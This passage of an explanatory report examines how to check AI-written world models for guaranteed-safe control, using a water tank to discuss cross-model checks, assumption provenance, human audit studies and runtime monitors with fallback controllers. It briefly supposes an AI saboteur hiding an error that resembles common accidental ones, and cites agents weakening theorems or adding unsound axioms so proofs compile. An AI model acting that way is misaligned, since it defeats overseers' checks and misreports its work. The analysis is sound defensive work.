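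Suppose the candidate models with no valve delay have a total probability of 90%, and those with a one-minute delay have 10%. The controller that opens the drain at a level of 90 then has only a 90% probability of being safe, so the engineer can see that the answer depends on the valve. Evidence can change these probabilities. Suppose someone opens the drain and sees the level rise for another minute. If this observation had a 90% chance under the models with a delay and a 1% chance under those without, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a delay from 10% to 91%.

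This works only if some candidate includes the delay. If the AI system gives the delay a probability of zero, no observation can raise it, although all the candidates might fit the data badly. A collection from a single AI system may also be much less varied than it looks. If the errors of 1,000 candidates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them is about as good as averaging two models with uncorrelated errors. The collection would be more useful if it also included candidates written by other developers' AI systems, candidates written by engineers and models fitted to logs.

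Dalrymple and colleagues' audit for Level 2 partly addresses this by checking whether the generator gives enough credence to particular models that people have written. If an engineer has written a model that includes the delay, the audit would reveal that the generator had ignored it.

### Rebuilding a compiler with a second compiler

Independent generation has solved one problem that looked impossible. Thompson's altered compiler hides a back door that appears in no source code and passes it on to every later version of itself. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a way to detect this using a second compiler from another origin:

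1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result has different machine code from the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler was built faithfully from its own source code, the rebuilt version will match it bit for bit, because compilers with the same behaviour have translated the same text. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alteration, the rebuilt version will lack it and the two will differ. The method also finds some ordinary compiler defects. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* (Wheeler, 2009) formally proves that the method works and demonstrates it on three compilers, including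 the widely used GCC.

Diverse double-compiling checks a compiler for hidden alterations by rebuilding it from source with a second compiler. It works because the source code determines exactly what the rebuilt compiler should do, so checking the result takes no judgement. The second compiler can be slow and produce inefficient machine code, as long as it translates this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same alteration. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant matching alterations in both compilers, and the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack.

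A plant manual doesn't determine a world model in this way. Two honest engineers could write different but equally good models of the tank, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and someone has to examine each difference. Agreement is also weaker evidence, because the manual may be incomplete. Wheeler's method has a similar limit, since it shows only that the machine code matches the source code. It would not detect a back door written openly in the source, and a person would have to read the source to find it.

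The lesson about choosing a second producer does apply to deliberate errors in world models. If an AI system planted an unusual error in its model of the tank, an unrelated system would be unlikely to make the same one, and the solver would find the difference. A saboteur would therefore do best to plant an error that others are likely to make by accident, such as leaving out the valve delay.

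## Can every assumption be traced to its source?

Engineers can trace every assumption written into a world model, but not the ones left out. Tracing is still useful because it exposes false confirmation, as when two matching models of the tank take their drain rules from the same sentence in a manual. An assumption's *provenance* is the record of where it came from, who or what wrote it, and which checks it has passed.

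### What a record should hold

A record for the tank's drain rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | If the level is 90 or more at the start of a minute, the drain removes 10 units during that minute |
| Source passage | "At 90 the controller opens the drain, which removes 10 units a minute" (plant description, page 3) |
| Author | A language model, with its version, working for a named engineer |
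| Date | The day the AI wrote the rule, and the edition of the plant description |
| Confidence | 90%, the engineer's estimate from the plant's earlier documents |
| Checks passed | The code compiles, and the verifier accepts the proof that uses the rule. Nobody has compared the rule with the valve |
| Conclusions that depend on it | The level stays below 98; the tank never overflows |

The record quotes the passage, so a reader can see that it doesn't specify when the water starts to flow. The date matters because the plant may have replaced the valve since then. A confidence of 90% means little without its basis, especially if an AI system rated its own reading. The entry on checks guards most directly against error laundering, because it shows that the verifier checked the proof but nobody compared the drain rule with the drain.

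The list of dependent conclusions matters when an assumption turns out to be wrong. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics in 2026. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. Engineers who discover the valve delay would also need to know which other safety claims use the same drain rule.

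*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, already provides a general format for such records, with three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as the drain rule or the plant description. An *activity* is something that happens to entities, such as the formalization. An *agent* bears some responsibility, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program. The drain rule was derived from the plant description and is attributable to the language model, which acted on behalf of the engineer. This last relation is called delegation, and it leaves the engineer with some responsibility for the result. The format can also describe the history of a record, so it can show that an AI wrote the record as well as the rule.

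The standard doesn't define when one thing counts as derived from another. It gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The painting doesn't derive from that paint, even though the artist used it. An AI system might open the valve's data sheet and take nothing from it. A log of the files it opened would include the data sheet, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model accounts for the valve.

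### Which assumptions did the proof use?

Computers can fill in the last field of the record, because a formal proof contains every step. In the proof assistant Lean, an *axiom* is a statement that the user declares without proving. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes three standard axioms that are known to be consistent and that much of ordinary mathematics uses.

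Other entries in the list are warnings. `sorryAx` means that somebody filled a gap in the proof with a placeholder that can prove anything. Another entry means that the proof depends on Lean's whole compiler, not only on its small kernel. An engineer can save the expected list next to the proof, and Lean will then report an error if a later change adds an axiom.

This is useful because AI agents do add assumptions. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found in its case studies that agents tend to weaken the theorems they have to prove, and to introduce unsound assumptions, when that gets the proof to compile. If the agent can't edit the saved list, the list would reveal a new axiom but not a weakened theorem.

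For the tank, the listing depends on how the AI wrote the model. If the AI declared the inflow bound, the drain rate and the update rule as axioms, all three appear. If it wrote them as conditions of the theorem ("if the inflow is at most 8, and ..."), they appear in the theorem's statement but not in the listing. If it wrote the drain rule into a definition of the tank, the listing omits the rule, although the proof depends on it just as much. An engineer who wants a complete record should therefore require every claim about the real plant to be an axiom or a condition. Conditions are safer, because contradictory axioms can make every proof that uses them worthless, and Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent.

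The list also depends on the particular proof, since another proof of the same theorem might avoid an axiom that this one uses. The course note *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that the command examines the proof from outside Lean's logic, so no Lean theorem can state that a proof avoided an axiom. According to its developers' description on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the gonzalgo package also shows which step introduced an axiom and how much of the axiom's use is avoidable.

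Automated solvers can narrow down the assumptions that need checking. To prove that the tank never overflows, a solver adds the assumption that it does and derives a contradiction with the model. Many solvers then report which assumptions they used, a set called an *unsatisfiable core*. The core may be larger than necessary, so an engineer can shrink it by removing one assumption at a time and running the solver again, restoring the assumption if the contradiction disappears. Every assumption in the final set is necessary, given the others. If the tank model also assumes that no water evaporates, the proof doesn't need that assumption, because evaporation can only lower the level. Nobody has to check it for this proof.

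There can be more than one minimal set. Suppose a year of meter readings shows an inflow of at most 8 units a minute, and a contract with the water company caps it at 9. Either bound is enough, since even an inflow of 9 keeps the level below 99. The procedure will discard whichever bound it tries to remove first and keep the other.

### Combining dependencies

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a truth maintenance system, a program that records what a reasoning system has concluded and why. The program gives each conclusion a *label*, a list of all the minimal sets of assumptions that are each enough to derive it. It removes a set from the label if the set contains a smaller set on the list or if its assumptions contradict each other.

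Let I be the inflow bound from the meter readings, K the bound from the contract, D the drain rate, and U the update rule, under which the drain acts at once. We leave out the starting level and the controller's own rule. The label for the claim that the inflow stays below 10 contains the sets {I} and {K}. The label for the claim that an open drain removes 10 units in the minute of the order contains the set {D, U}. The program combines the claims by joining each set from one label with each set from the other, so the label for "the tank never overflows" contains {I, D, U} and {K, D, U}.

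This system can also handle contradictory assumptions, which allow an ordinary verifier to prove anything. Suppose the AI copies U from the plant description and adds V, an assumption from the data sheet that the drain opens a minute after the order. Once U and V are found to conflict, the system records {U, V} as a *nogood*, a set whose members can't all be true, and removes every set that contains both. Conclusions that need only one of them remain. If somebody then times the valve and finds that U is false, {U} becomes a nogood too. Both sets in the label for "the tank never overflows" contain U, so the label is now empty, which shows that the claim has lost its support without anyone having to reread the proofs.

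De Kleer's earlier work on faulty electronic circuits used labels to find which component had failed, with each assumption being that a particular component worked properly. A measurement that contradicted a prediction showed that at least one assumption behind the prediction was false, and the program could then choose the measurement that would reveal most about the unverified assumptions. If the real tank overflowed, each of its two sets of assumptions would have to contain a false one. D and U are in both sets, so the drain is a sensible place to start.

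A label lists the assumptions but doesn't show how strong the support is. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed a way to calculate this for database queries. Each item in the database gets a symbol. When a result needs two items together, their symbols are multiplied, and when either would do, they are added. A *semiring* is a set with addition and multiplication that follow the usual rules of algebra but don't require subtraction. For the tank, with lower-case letters for the same four assumptions, the expression is:

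(i + k) · d · u

Now we can replace each assumption with its source. Let r be the meter readings, c the contract and m the plant manual. The drain rate and the update rule both come from m, so the expression becomes:

(r + c) · m · m = rm² + cm²

The square shows that the proof uses the manual twice. To count origins, we need a variant in which a repeated source counts once, so that m · m = m. The expression then becomes rm + cm, so the three assumptions the proof needs come from only two origins, either the readings and the manual or the contract and the manual. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes a semiring that works this way. Its values are collections of sets, and multiplication joins the sets, so {m} joined with {m} is {m}.

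The difference matters when we assign probabilities. Suppose the readings have a 95% chance of being right, the contract 80% and the manual 90%, and the three sources are independent. The table shows what happens if we mistake one manual for two.

| Situation | Manual counted as two independent sources | Manual counted once |
|---|---|---|
| The proof needs the readings and both passages from the manual | 77% | 86% |
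| Either of two passages from the manual would be enough | 99% | 90% |

Double counting makes a conclusion look too weak when it needs both passages and, more dangerously, too strong when it needs only one.

If we include the contract, the probability that at least one inflow bound is right is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 99%, so the whole proof holds with probability 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. More evidence about the inflow could raise this to at most 90%, because m is a factor in both terms. To get a stronger guarantee, an engineer has to check the drain.

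These figures depend on treating the manual as entirely right or entirely wrong. A real manual can give the right rate but omit the timing. We could give each passage its own symbol, but then the expression would no longer show that the passages come from the same manual, so a careful record needs both the separate symbols and the shared source.

A plain list of sources would lose information. Green and colleagues describe two query results that depend on the same two items. One result can be derived from the first item alone and the other from the second alone, so if we stop trusting the first item, only the second result can still be derived. In a 2017 talk quoted in Northeastern DataLab's course slides, Tannen compared tracking only which sources are used together to keeping a log, and argued that tracking alternative derivations as well is essential for questions of trust.

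The full expression is also the most general record. *Provenance Semirings* proves that we can use it to compute the result for any other commutative semiring, and *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) makes the same point. For instance, an engineer who would rather not multiply uncertain probabilities can use the minimum instead of the product and the maximum instead of the sum. The tank proof then scores 0.9, the score of its weakest indispensable source.

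### How INDRA records the sources of biological models

Biologists have built the closest thing to such records for large machine-assembled models. Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017) introduced INDRA in *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*. The system reads simple English descriptions of how molecules interact, converts them into a standard intermediate form and turns that into a model that a computer can run.

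*Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale* (Bachman, Gyori and Sorger, 2023) extended INDRA to the research literature. Six reading programs processed 567,507 articles, and INDRA combined the results with entries from curated databases. It merged duplicates into about 900,000 distinct statements about human proteins, such as "TP53 binds MDM2". Each statement keeps a list of its mentions, with the source sentence and an identifier for the paper, so a user can trace a line of the model back to the sentence it came from.

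The evidence in those records is uneven. For 63% of the statements, the only evidence is a single sentence or database entry, while "TP53 binds MDM2" has 2,494 pieces of evidence.

Bachman and Gyori's group also measured how often the reading programs correctly interpreted the sentences they cited. Two of the researchers judged whether the cited sentences supported each of 1,800 statements. The table shows how many statements were correct when a program had found one mention and when it had found ten.

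| Reading program | Correct with one mention | Correct with ten mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Sparser | 9 of 25 (36%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Reach | 57 of 119 (48%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| MedScan | 63 of 96 (66%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| TRIPS | 158 of 199 (79%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| RLIMS-P | 87 of 109 (80%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

More mentions usually help, but only up to a point, because some errors are systematic. Sparser extracted the claim that the proteins MAOA and MAOB bind to each other from ten mentions in ten papers. All ten extractions were wrong because the papers described a statistical association, which Sparser processed as a physical one.

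INDRA estimates reliability with a *belief score* that allows for this. If s is a program's rate of systematic errors and e its rate of random ones, the chance that a statement with k mentions is wrong is:

s + (1 − s)eᵏ

With s = 5% and e = 30%, the chance of error is 34% after one mention and 8% after three. After ten it is about 5%, and further mentions cannot reduce it below that. For statements that only Reach had found, accuracy improved from one mention to two but hardly improved after that. Support from a second program was more informative.

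Different programs sometimes made the same mistake, though. One paper reported that its authors had "not identified direct phosphorylation" of one protein by another, but three programs recorded that the phosphorylation takes place. To keep the formula for combining the programs' scores simple, Bachman and colleagues assumed that errors were independent, although their own data showed that this wasn't fully true.

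A second study, *Humans and machines in biomedical knowledge curation*, reports a much lower figure. Researchers used INDRA's database to build a model of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. They kept only statements that the software had extracted from the text completely correctly, and 9.27% remained. This standard is stricter than Bachman and colleagues', whose sample also favoured statements with many mentions. The reading programs rely on grammatical parsing and word patterns, so today's language models may well do better. But these results suggest that how often a citation supports its assumption depends heavily on the program reading the text and on what counts as correct, so somebody should measure that rate before anyone relies on the citations.

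### Records for AI-written proofs

Several 2026 projects record the assumptions or authorship of AI-written formal work. Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries can't crash. According to *ProofStudio*, the proofs hold under explicit assumptions about how the code runs and limits on its inputs. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that the proofs depend on whether its specifications and machine models are adequate.

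*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) uses labels to describe how much of a formalization a person wrote. They include "human-written", with very limited use of AI, and "AI-crafted", in which a person directs the design while the AI suggests definitions and fills in proofs. For a world model, such labels would be more useful on each assumption, because a label on the whole model would not show that an AI wrote the one line about the drain.

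Recording who wrote each assumption can also reveal how little of the checking was independent. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of whether language models can fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, discloses that AI models generated its specifications, axioms and proofs. The auditors and judges that examined them are also language models. The researchers reviewed the AI-assisted work and admitted an item only after it passed a series of checks. A provenance record for one of the axioms would still list a language model as the author and others among the checkers, and a reader who knows that language models share errors would give those checks less weight.

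*AutoAssumption* (2026) has a language model split an algorithm into assumptions that Lean can use to check a proof that the algorithm meets its requirements. Changing the assumptions then suggests new algorithms. Some assumptions stay implicit, including some about the processor's structure. Another run could produce a different list that still supports the proof, so two records for the same algorithm might both be accurate and still not match. The researchers haven't measured how much the lists vary.

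*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that formal evidence is meaningful because of its explicit limits, and that AI can help produce this evidence as long as others can inspect it independently. This seems right for limits that someone has written down.

### The missing valve entry

The valve delay has no entry in the tank's record. Even if every field is complete and accurate and the algebra combines them correctly, the proof will still be wrong about the tank. De Kleer left it to the problem solver or its designer to decide which assumptions to create, and noted that this can be difficult.

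A checklist can make some omissions visible. Suppose every model of a plant must state how long each device takes to respond to an order and the source of that figure. The AI would then have to write "the drain responds at once" as a separate assumption. If we call this assumption t, the expression for the proof becomes (r + c) · m · t. The plant description gives no source for t, so both terms now include an unsupported assumption as a factor.

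Once the delay has an entry, we can work out how long a delay the proof allows. Suppose the drain opens x minutes after the order. The level is below 98 when the controller gives the order, and at most 8x units arrive before the drain opens, so the level stays below 98 + 8x. This is at most 100 if x is at most a quarter of a minute, so the controller is safe if the valve opens within 15 seconds. An engineer who reads that will probably check the data sheet, which gives a delay of a full minute.

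A checklist only covers what its author thought of. Response times, units, operating ranges and equipment failures apply to most plants, so one group of engineers could write those entries for everyone. A complete list for a hospital would be much harder to write. An AI system that has to fill in every field may also invent an entry, such as "0 seconds (plant description, page 3)".

### False sources

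Software can catch many invented citations by searching the document for the quoted words, but it can't tell whether those words support the assumption. In the drain-filter example, the AI would quote the manual's sentence correctly and still take "biweekly" to mean twice a week. A second source would help only if it has a different origin.

An AI may also have written the source. If an AI wrote the plant description by summarizing older documents, it may have left out the valve delay, and the drain rule would then cite a page that looks authoritative. Formal libraries can have the same problem. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes Tau Ceti, a project to build a foundational library of mathematics written by AI, so a later proof could cite a definition that no person wrote.

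So an engineer should follow each chain of sources back to a measurement or to a person who knows the plant. If the manual and a training guide both come from one AI summary, they count as a single origin and should have the same symbol in the algebra. W3C's format can express this, since it lets a document have its own history. But someone must have recorded that history when the document was written, and many plants will have manuals whose authors nobody can identify.

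### Too many records to read

A complete record can be far longer than the model it describes. Spending one minute on each of INDRA's 900,000 statements would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Even when reviewers can't read the whole record, tracing can help them decide where to start. They can skip assumptions that a conclusion doesn't need and look first at sources that appear in every term of an expression. In the tank example, they would check the plant manual before the meter readings and the contract.

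Reviewers could also start with the assumptions that have the lowest confidence scores, but this is risky if an AI supplied the scores. If it gave high confidence to the assumption that the drain opens at once, that assumption would be near the bottom of the list even if it were wrong. Sorting assumptions by how many conclusions depend on them is safer, because a program can count those conclusions from the proofs without using the AI's confidence scores.

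## Can human audit or real-world data catch what AI checkers miss?

Human audit and real-world data can both catch mistakes that AI checkers miss, but neither does so reliably. In experiments, people often approved formal specifications that allowed failure, yet some of the stronger guaranteed-safe designs, such as Level 3 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, depend on a full audit by human experts. Measurements from a running system can expose a wrong model, but sometimes an accident is the first sign of the mistake.

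### Can people tell what a specification allows?

Engineers often write specifications for machines in *temporal logic*, a family of languages for describing how things change over time. In signal temporal logic (STL), an engineer could write that the water level must stay below 100 throughout the next hour, or that it must fall below 80 at some point in the next ten minutes. Researchers often describe such formulas as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the papers' own authors.

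They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant answered 30 questions about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification that the blue team's moves would follow. Participants had to decide whether blue was certain to win, could also lose, or had no plan that could satisfy the specification.

They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the study guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer without reading them would have scored about 50%.

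Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An auditor of the tank would do the same by approving the model after imagining an ordinary day on which the controller copes. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. English translations of the formulas didn't improve accuracy, although participants preferred them.

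A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps people check specifications. The 55 participants judged whether a specification guaranteed a win, so guessing would score 50%. One group had to draw three winning routes before answering yes, or one losing route before answering no. A second group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes. Accuracy averaged 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Drawing three winning routes is weak evidence that a specification guarantees a win, because another route that satisfies it may lose.

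Most participants in these two experiments were members of the public who had only just learned the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who already knew linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that describes a sequence of steps. The project began after a research talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that the speaker and the rest of the audience missed. The researchers surveyed 90 students to find out which formulas cause confusion, then tested three more groups.

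| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is an argument for letting AI write them and having people review them. But some misreadings would hide serious mistakes. In LTL, "the drain is open until the level is below 80" also means that the level does get below 80 at some point. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this. If an AI put this formula into a tank model as an assumption, the model would only cover cases where the drain works, and many reviewers wouldn't notice.

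Another common misreading was to mentally add "always" to an LTL formula that lacked it, which some readers did, including researchers. Without "always", the formula applies only to the first step. These readers might think "the level is below 100" gives the guarantee the plant needs, when it covers only the first minute.

Siu and colleagues' task was closer to a real audit than translation is, because an auditor has to work out everything that a formula permits. But nobody in these experiments audited a system from their own field with plenty of time, as Level 3 would require, and experts on the tank might do much better.

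### Reviewing AI work that has already passed its checks

An auditor normally receives an AI-written model after the compiler and the verifier have accepted it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in ordinary programming. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent to complete six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

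Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the checks had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, though some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

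A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the best time to audit a world model is right after a visible failure.

No group in this experiment reviewed the same code without the passing checks, so we can't tell whether the checks caused the overconfidence. Carreira and Mendes (2025), in *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, ran studies with 15 and then 200 people and concluded that users find formal verification desirable, but auditors may react differently.

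A second AI may not help human reviewers find the worst problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The developers found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

Asking people whether a specification looks right is also a poor test. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. These ratings are reassuring only if the specifications were correct, and the study didn't measure how many errors the students could find.

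People can also launder their own errors. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) describes a small study in which people formalized mathematical proofs with or without AI tools. A few formalized a statement incorrectly and then correctly proved the wrong statement.

Careful experts can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher with experience in Lean reviewed 300 reference specification problems without AI help. The reviewer compared each part with the problem's description and recorded an error only with a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the specifications correct found one more. We don't know how many errors both methods missed. Errors were more common in easy problems (9.7%) than in hard ones (5.5%), so simple-looking parts need review too.

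Suppose that 5% of world models contain a serious permanent error and that reviewers never reject a good model. If they catch 39% of the faulty ones, as the Python programmers did, 3.1% of the models they approve are still faulty. If they catch 21 of every 22, 0.2% are. We therefore learn little about the remaining risk from a report that states only that "experts audited the model."

Even a careful reviewer may miss the valve delay. The reviewer for *AuXSpec* could compare each specification with a description of what it should say, but the description of the plant doesn't mention the delay. An auditor working only from documents would approve the drain rule, but someone who has watched the valve might not.

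### Who should choose the examples?

Someone who has watched the valve may not be able to read formulas, so researchers have built tools that show people concrete examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a project that translated dangerous driving situations into STL. The researchers had backgrounds in logic, but they still found that a program that generates behaviours to illustrate a formula helped them find gaps between the formula and its intended meaning.

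Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several specifications is right, because people tend to approve a specification shown on its own. The system in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does something similar. When two candidate formalizations remain, it finds a case in which they differ, such as adding an empty element to a collection, and the user's decision on whether to allow that case determines which candidate to keep. The researchers simulated the user with a program that knew the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), in which a teacher labels example sequences, also leaves a study with human users for future work.

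*NeuroSTAR* (2026) extends the idea to several candidate formulas. For each formula, it generates sequences that only this formula accepts, and sequences that this formula rejects but at least one other accepts. It then uses these examples to refine the formulas.

These methods show only examples on which candidates disagree, so they never reveal a blind spot that all the candidates share, such as the valve delay. An AI that chooses examples by its own judgement has a similar problem. It might show the tank in a storm and in a drought, but never in the minute after the controller orders the drain open.

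A fixed rule for choosing examples would avoid this. The rule could require at least one example for every line of the model, including an outcome that the model rules out. For the drain rule, the user might see this:

- The level is 92, and the controller orders the drain open.
- According to the model, the level will be between 82 and 90 a minute later.
- The model rules out a level of 100.

An operator who knows the valve might object to the third line without reading any logic. Outcomes that the model rules out are especially useful because if even one of them happens, the model isn't sound.

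This kind of audit is untested, and it has limits even in theory. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) examines how much a finite set of labelled examples can reveal about a formula. Patterns that each stand for a whole family of examples can identify some formulas that concrete finite examples cannot. So a person could agree with every example they are shown and still approve the wrong formula.

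A formal model is easier to check against what a person meant than against a physical system. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks students' proofs in Lean and uses back-translation to show each student, in ordinary language, how it interpreted each step. The student can compare this with what they had in mind. An auditor of the tank has to compare the model with a valve, and can't learn how fast the valve opens just by thinking about it.

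### What a monitor on the tank would detect

A *runtime monitor* is a program that compares a running system with its model's predictions and triggers a fallback when they diverge. It can reveal a delay that nobody thought of. General tests are unlikely to do this, since *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for evaluating world models for safety-critical use.

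Suppose the monitor reads the level once a minute, and its fallback is to shut off the inflow. When the controller orders the drain open, the model predicts that the level will fall by between 2 and 10 units in the next minute. But the real valve is slow, so the level rises by 8 at full inflow. The monitor raises the alarm at the end of that minute, which is too late if the level was above 92 when the controller gave the order.

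The level at that moment can be anywhere from 90 to just under 98. If every level in this range is equally likely, it is 92 or lower a quarter of the time. So a quarter of first failures produce a harmless warning, and the rest are overflows.

A faster monitor would help. The level is below 98 when the controller gives the order, and it rises by at most 2 units in 15 seconds. If the monitor raises the alarm and the fallback shuts off the inflow within those 15 seconds, the tank doesn't overflow.

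This requires an accurate level meter. If each reading can be off by up to e units, the difference between two readings can be off by up to 2e. In s minutes, a working drain lowers the level by at least 2s, while a shut drain lets it rise by 8s at full inflow. To tell the two apart without false alarms, the gap of 10s between these changes must be larger than 4e. With s = 0.25, e must be below 0.625 units, even if the fallback acts instantly.

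The monitor would do better against some mistakes than others. The table assumes one reading a minute.

| Mistake | First sign | Is the first warning harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| The valve opens a minute late | The level rises after the order | Only if the level was 92 or lower at the order |
| The drain removes 7 units, not 10 | The level rises by 1 at full inflow instead of falling by 2 | Yes, the level is still below 99 |
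| A storm brings 12 units, not 8, while the drain is shut | The level rises by 12 in a minute | Only if the level was 88 or lower |
| The specification is too weak, so the controller always keeps the drain open | None | There is no warning |

In the last row, the tank runs empty exactly as the model predicts. The monitor compares the tank with the model, so only people can notice that the operators wanted something else.

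Full inflow is also the worst case. If at most 2 units a minute are flowing in when the valve first opens late, the level stays below 100 wherever it started, and the delay warns the plant without causing harm. Engineers can also check for the delay deliberately by ordering the drain open while the tank is half empty and watching the level for two minutes.

### Allowing for a slow valve in advance

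An engineer can also make the model more conservative, so that the controller is safe even if the valve is slow. Suppose the valve may lag by up to d minutes and the controller opens the drain at a threshold T. If the level is just under T at the start of a minute, the controller does nothing, and almost 8 units can arrive before it gives the order. Another 8d units can arrive before the valve opens. The tank is safe if T + 8 + 8d is at most 100, so:

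T ≤ 100 − 8(1 + d)

| Longest delay the model allows | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| 1 minute | 84 |
| 3 minutes | 68 |
| 11.5 minutes | 0 |

If the model allows for three minutes, the controller opens the drain at 68 instead of 92, so the plant can store about a quarter less water before draining. If the model allows for 11.5 minutes, the controller must keep the drain open all the time, which is safe but useless.

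The formula helps only if someone has thought of the delay, because a model without a delay has no d to increase. An AI told to be cautious might raise the inflow limit from 8 to 9 and lower the threshold to 91. But the drain would still open instantly in the model, and the real tank could still overflow.

A general safety margin doesn't depend on knowing the cause. If the engineer treats the tank as holding only 80 units, the threshold is 72, and the real tank can tolerate even an unexpected delay of up to two and a half minutes. But the size of the margin is a guess, and the margin won't help for long if a storm keeps bringing more water than the drain can remove.

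A small margin works much better with a monitor. With a threshold of 84, the level is below 92 when the controller gives the order, and below 100 a minute later even if the valve hasn't moved. The monitor then raises the alarm and the fallback shuts off the inflow in time. This protects the tank if the valve opens three minutes late or never opens. The conservative model alone would need a threshold of 68 to handle a three-minute delay, and it has no safe threshold for a valve that never opens.

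### Is a guarantee that needs a monitor still a guarantee?

Ammann treats runtime monitoring as a further layer of defence. She accepts that the world model may differ from the world, but argues that a monitor can detect this and switch the system to more cautious behaviour. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He also dismisses the idea that people can build sound over-approximations that are still informative enough to be useful.

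Part of this disagreement is about the word "guarantee". The guarantee covers only the model, so it makes sense to also have a monitor that tests the model against the real tank. But the word can mislead people like the plant manager, who will take it as a claim about the tank. One supporter of the approach, who sees it as one imperfect layer among several, concedes that the name is then a misnomer.

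A bigger question is what the proof adds once the plant has a monitor and a fallback. Ammann describes a two-controller design that suggests an answer. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple one serves as a backup. The proof only has to show that the system stays in a state from which the backup can recover for a short period, at least two steps, rather than that the advanced controller is safe forever.

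For the tank, the backup could be the device that shuts off the inflow. At the start of each minute, a small program lets the AI control the drain freely if the level is 92 or lower, and otherwise shuts off the inflow for that minute. The level can't rise above 100 even if the drain never opens. The proof assumes the limit of 8 units a minute and a shut-off that works immediately, but it assumes nothing about the drain, so the missing valve delay can no longer make the proof wrong about the tank.

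The shut-off device might also have a delay that the model leaves out. But engineers can test one simple device far more thoroughly than a model of the whole plant. This solution requires a safe state to fall back on, which many systems, unlike a tank, don't have. A hospital can't stop patients from arriving, and cutting off part of a power grid can itself cause harm. Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well, and does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.
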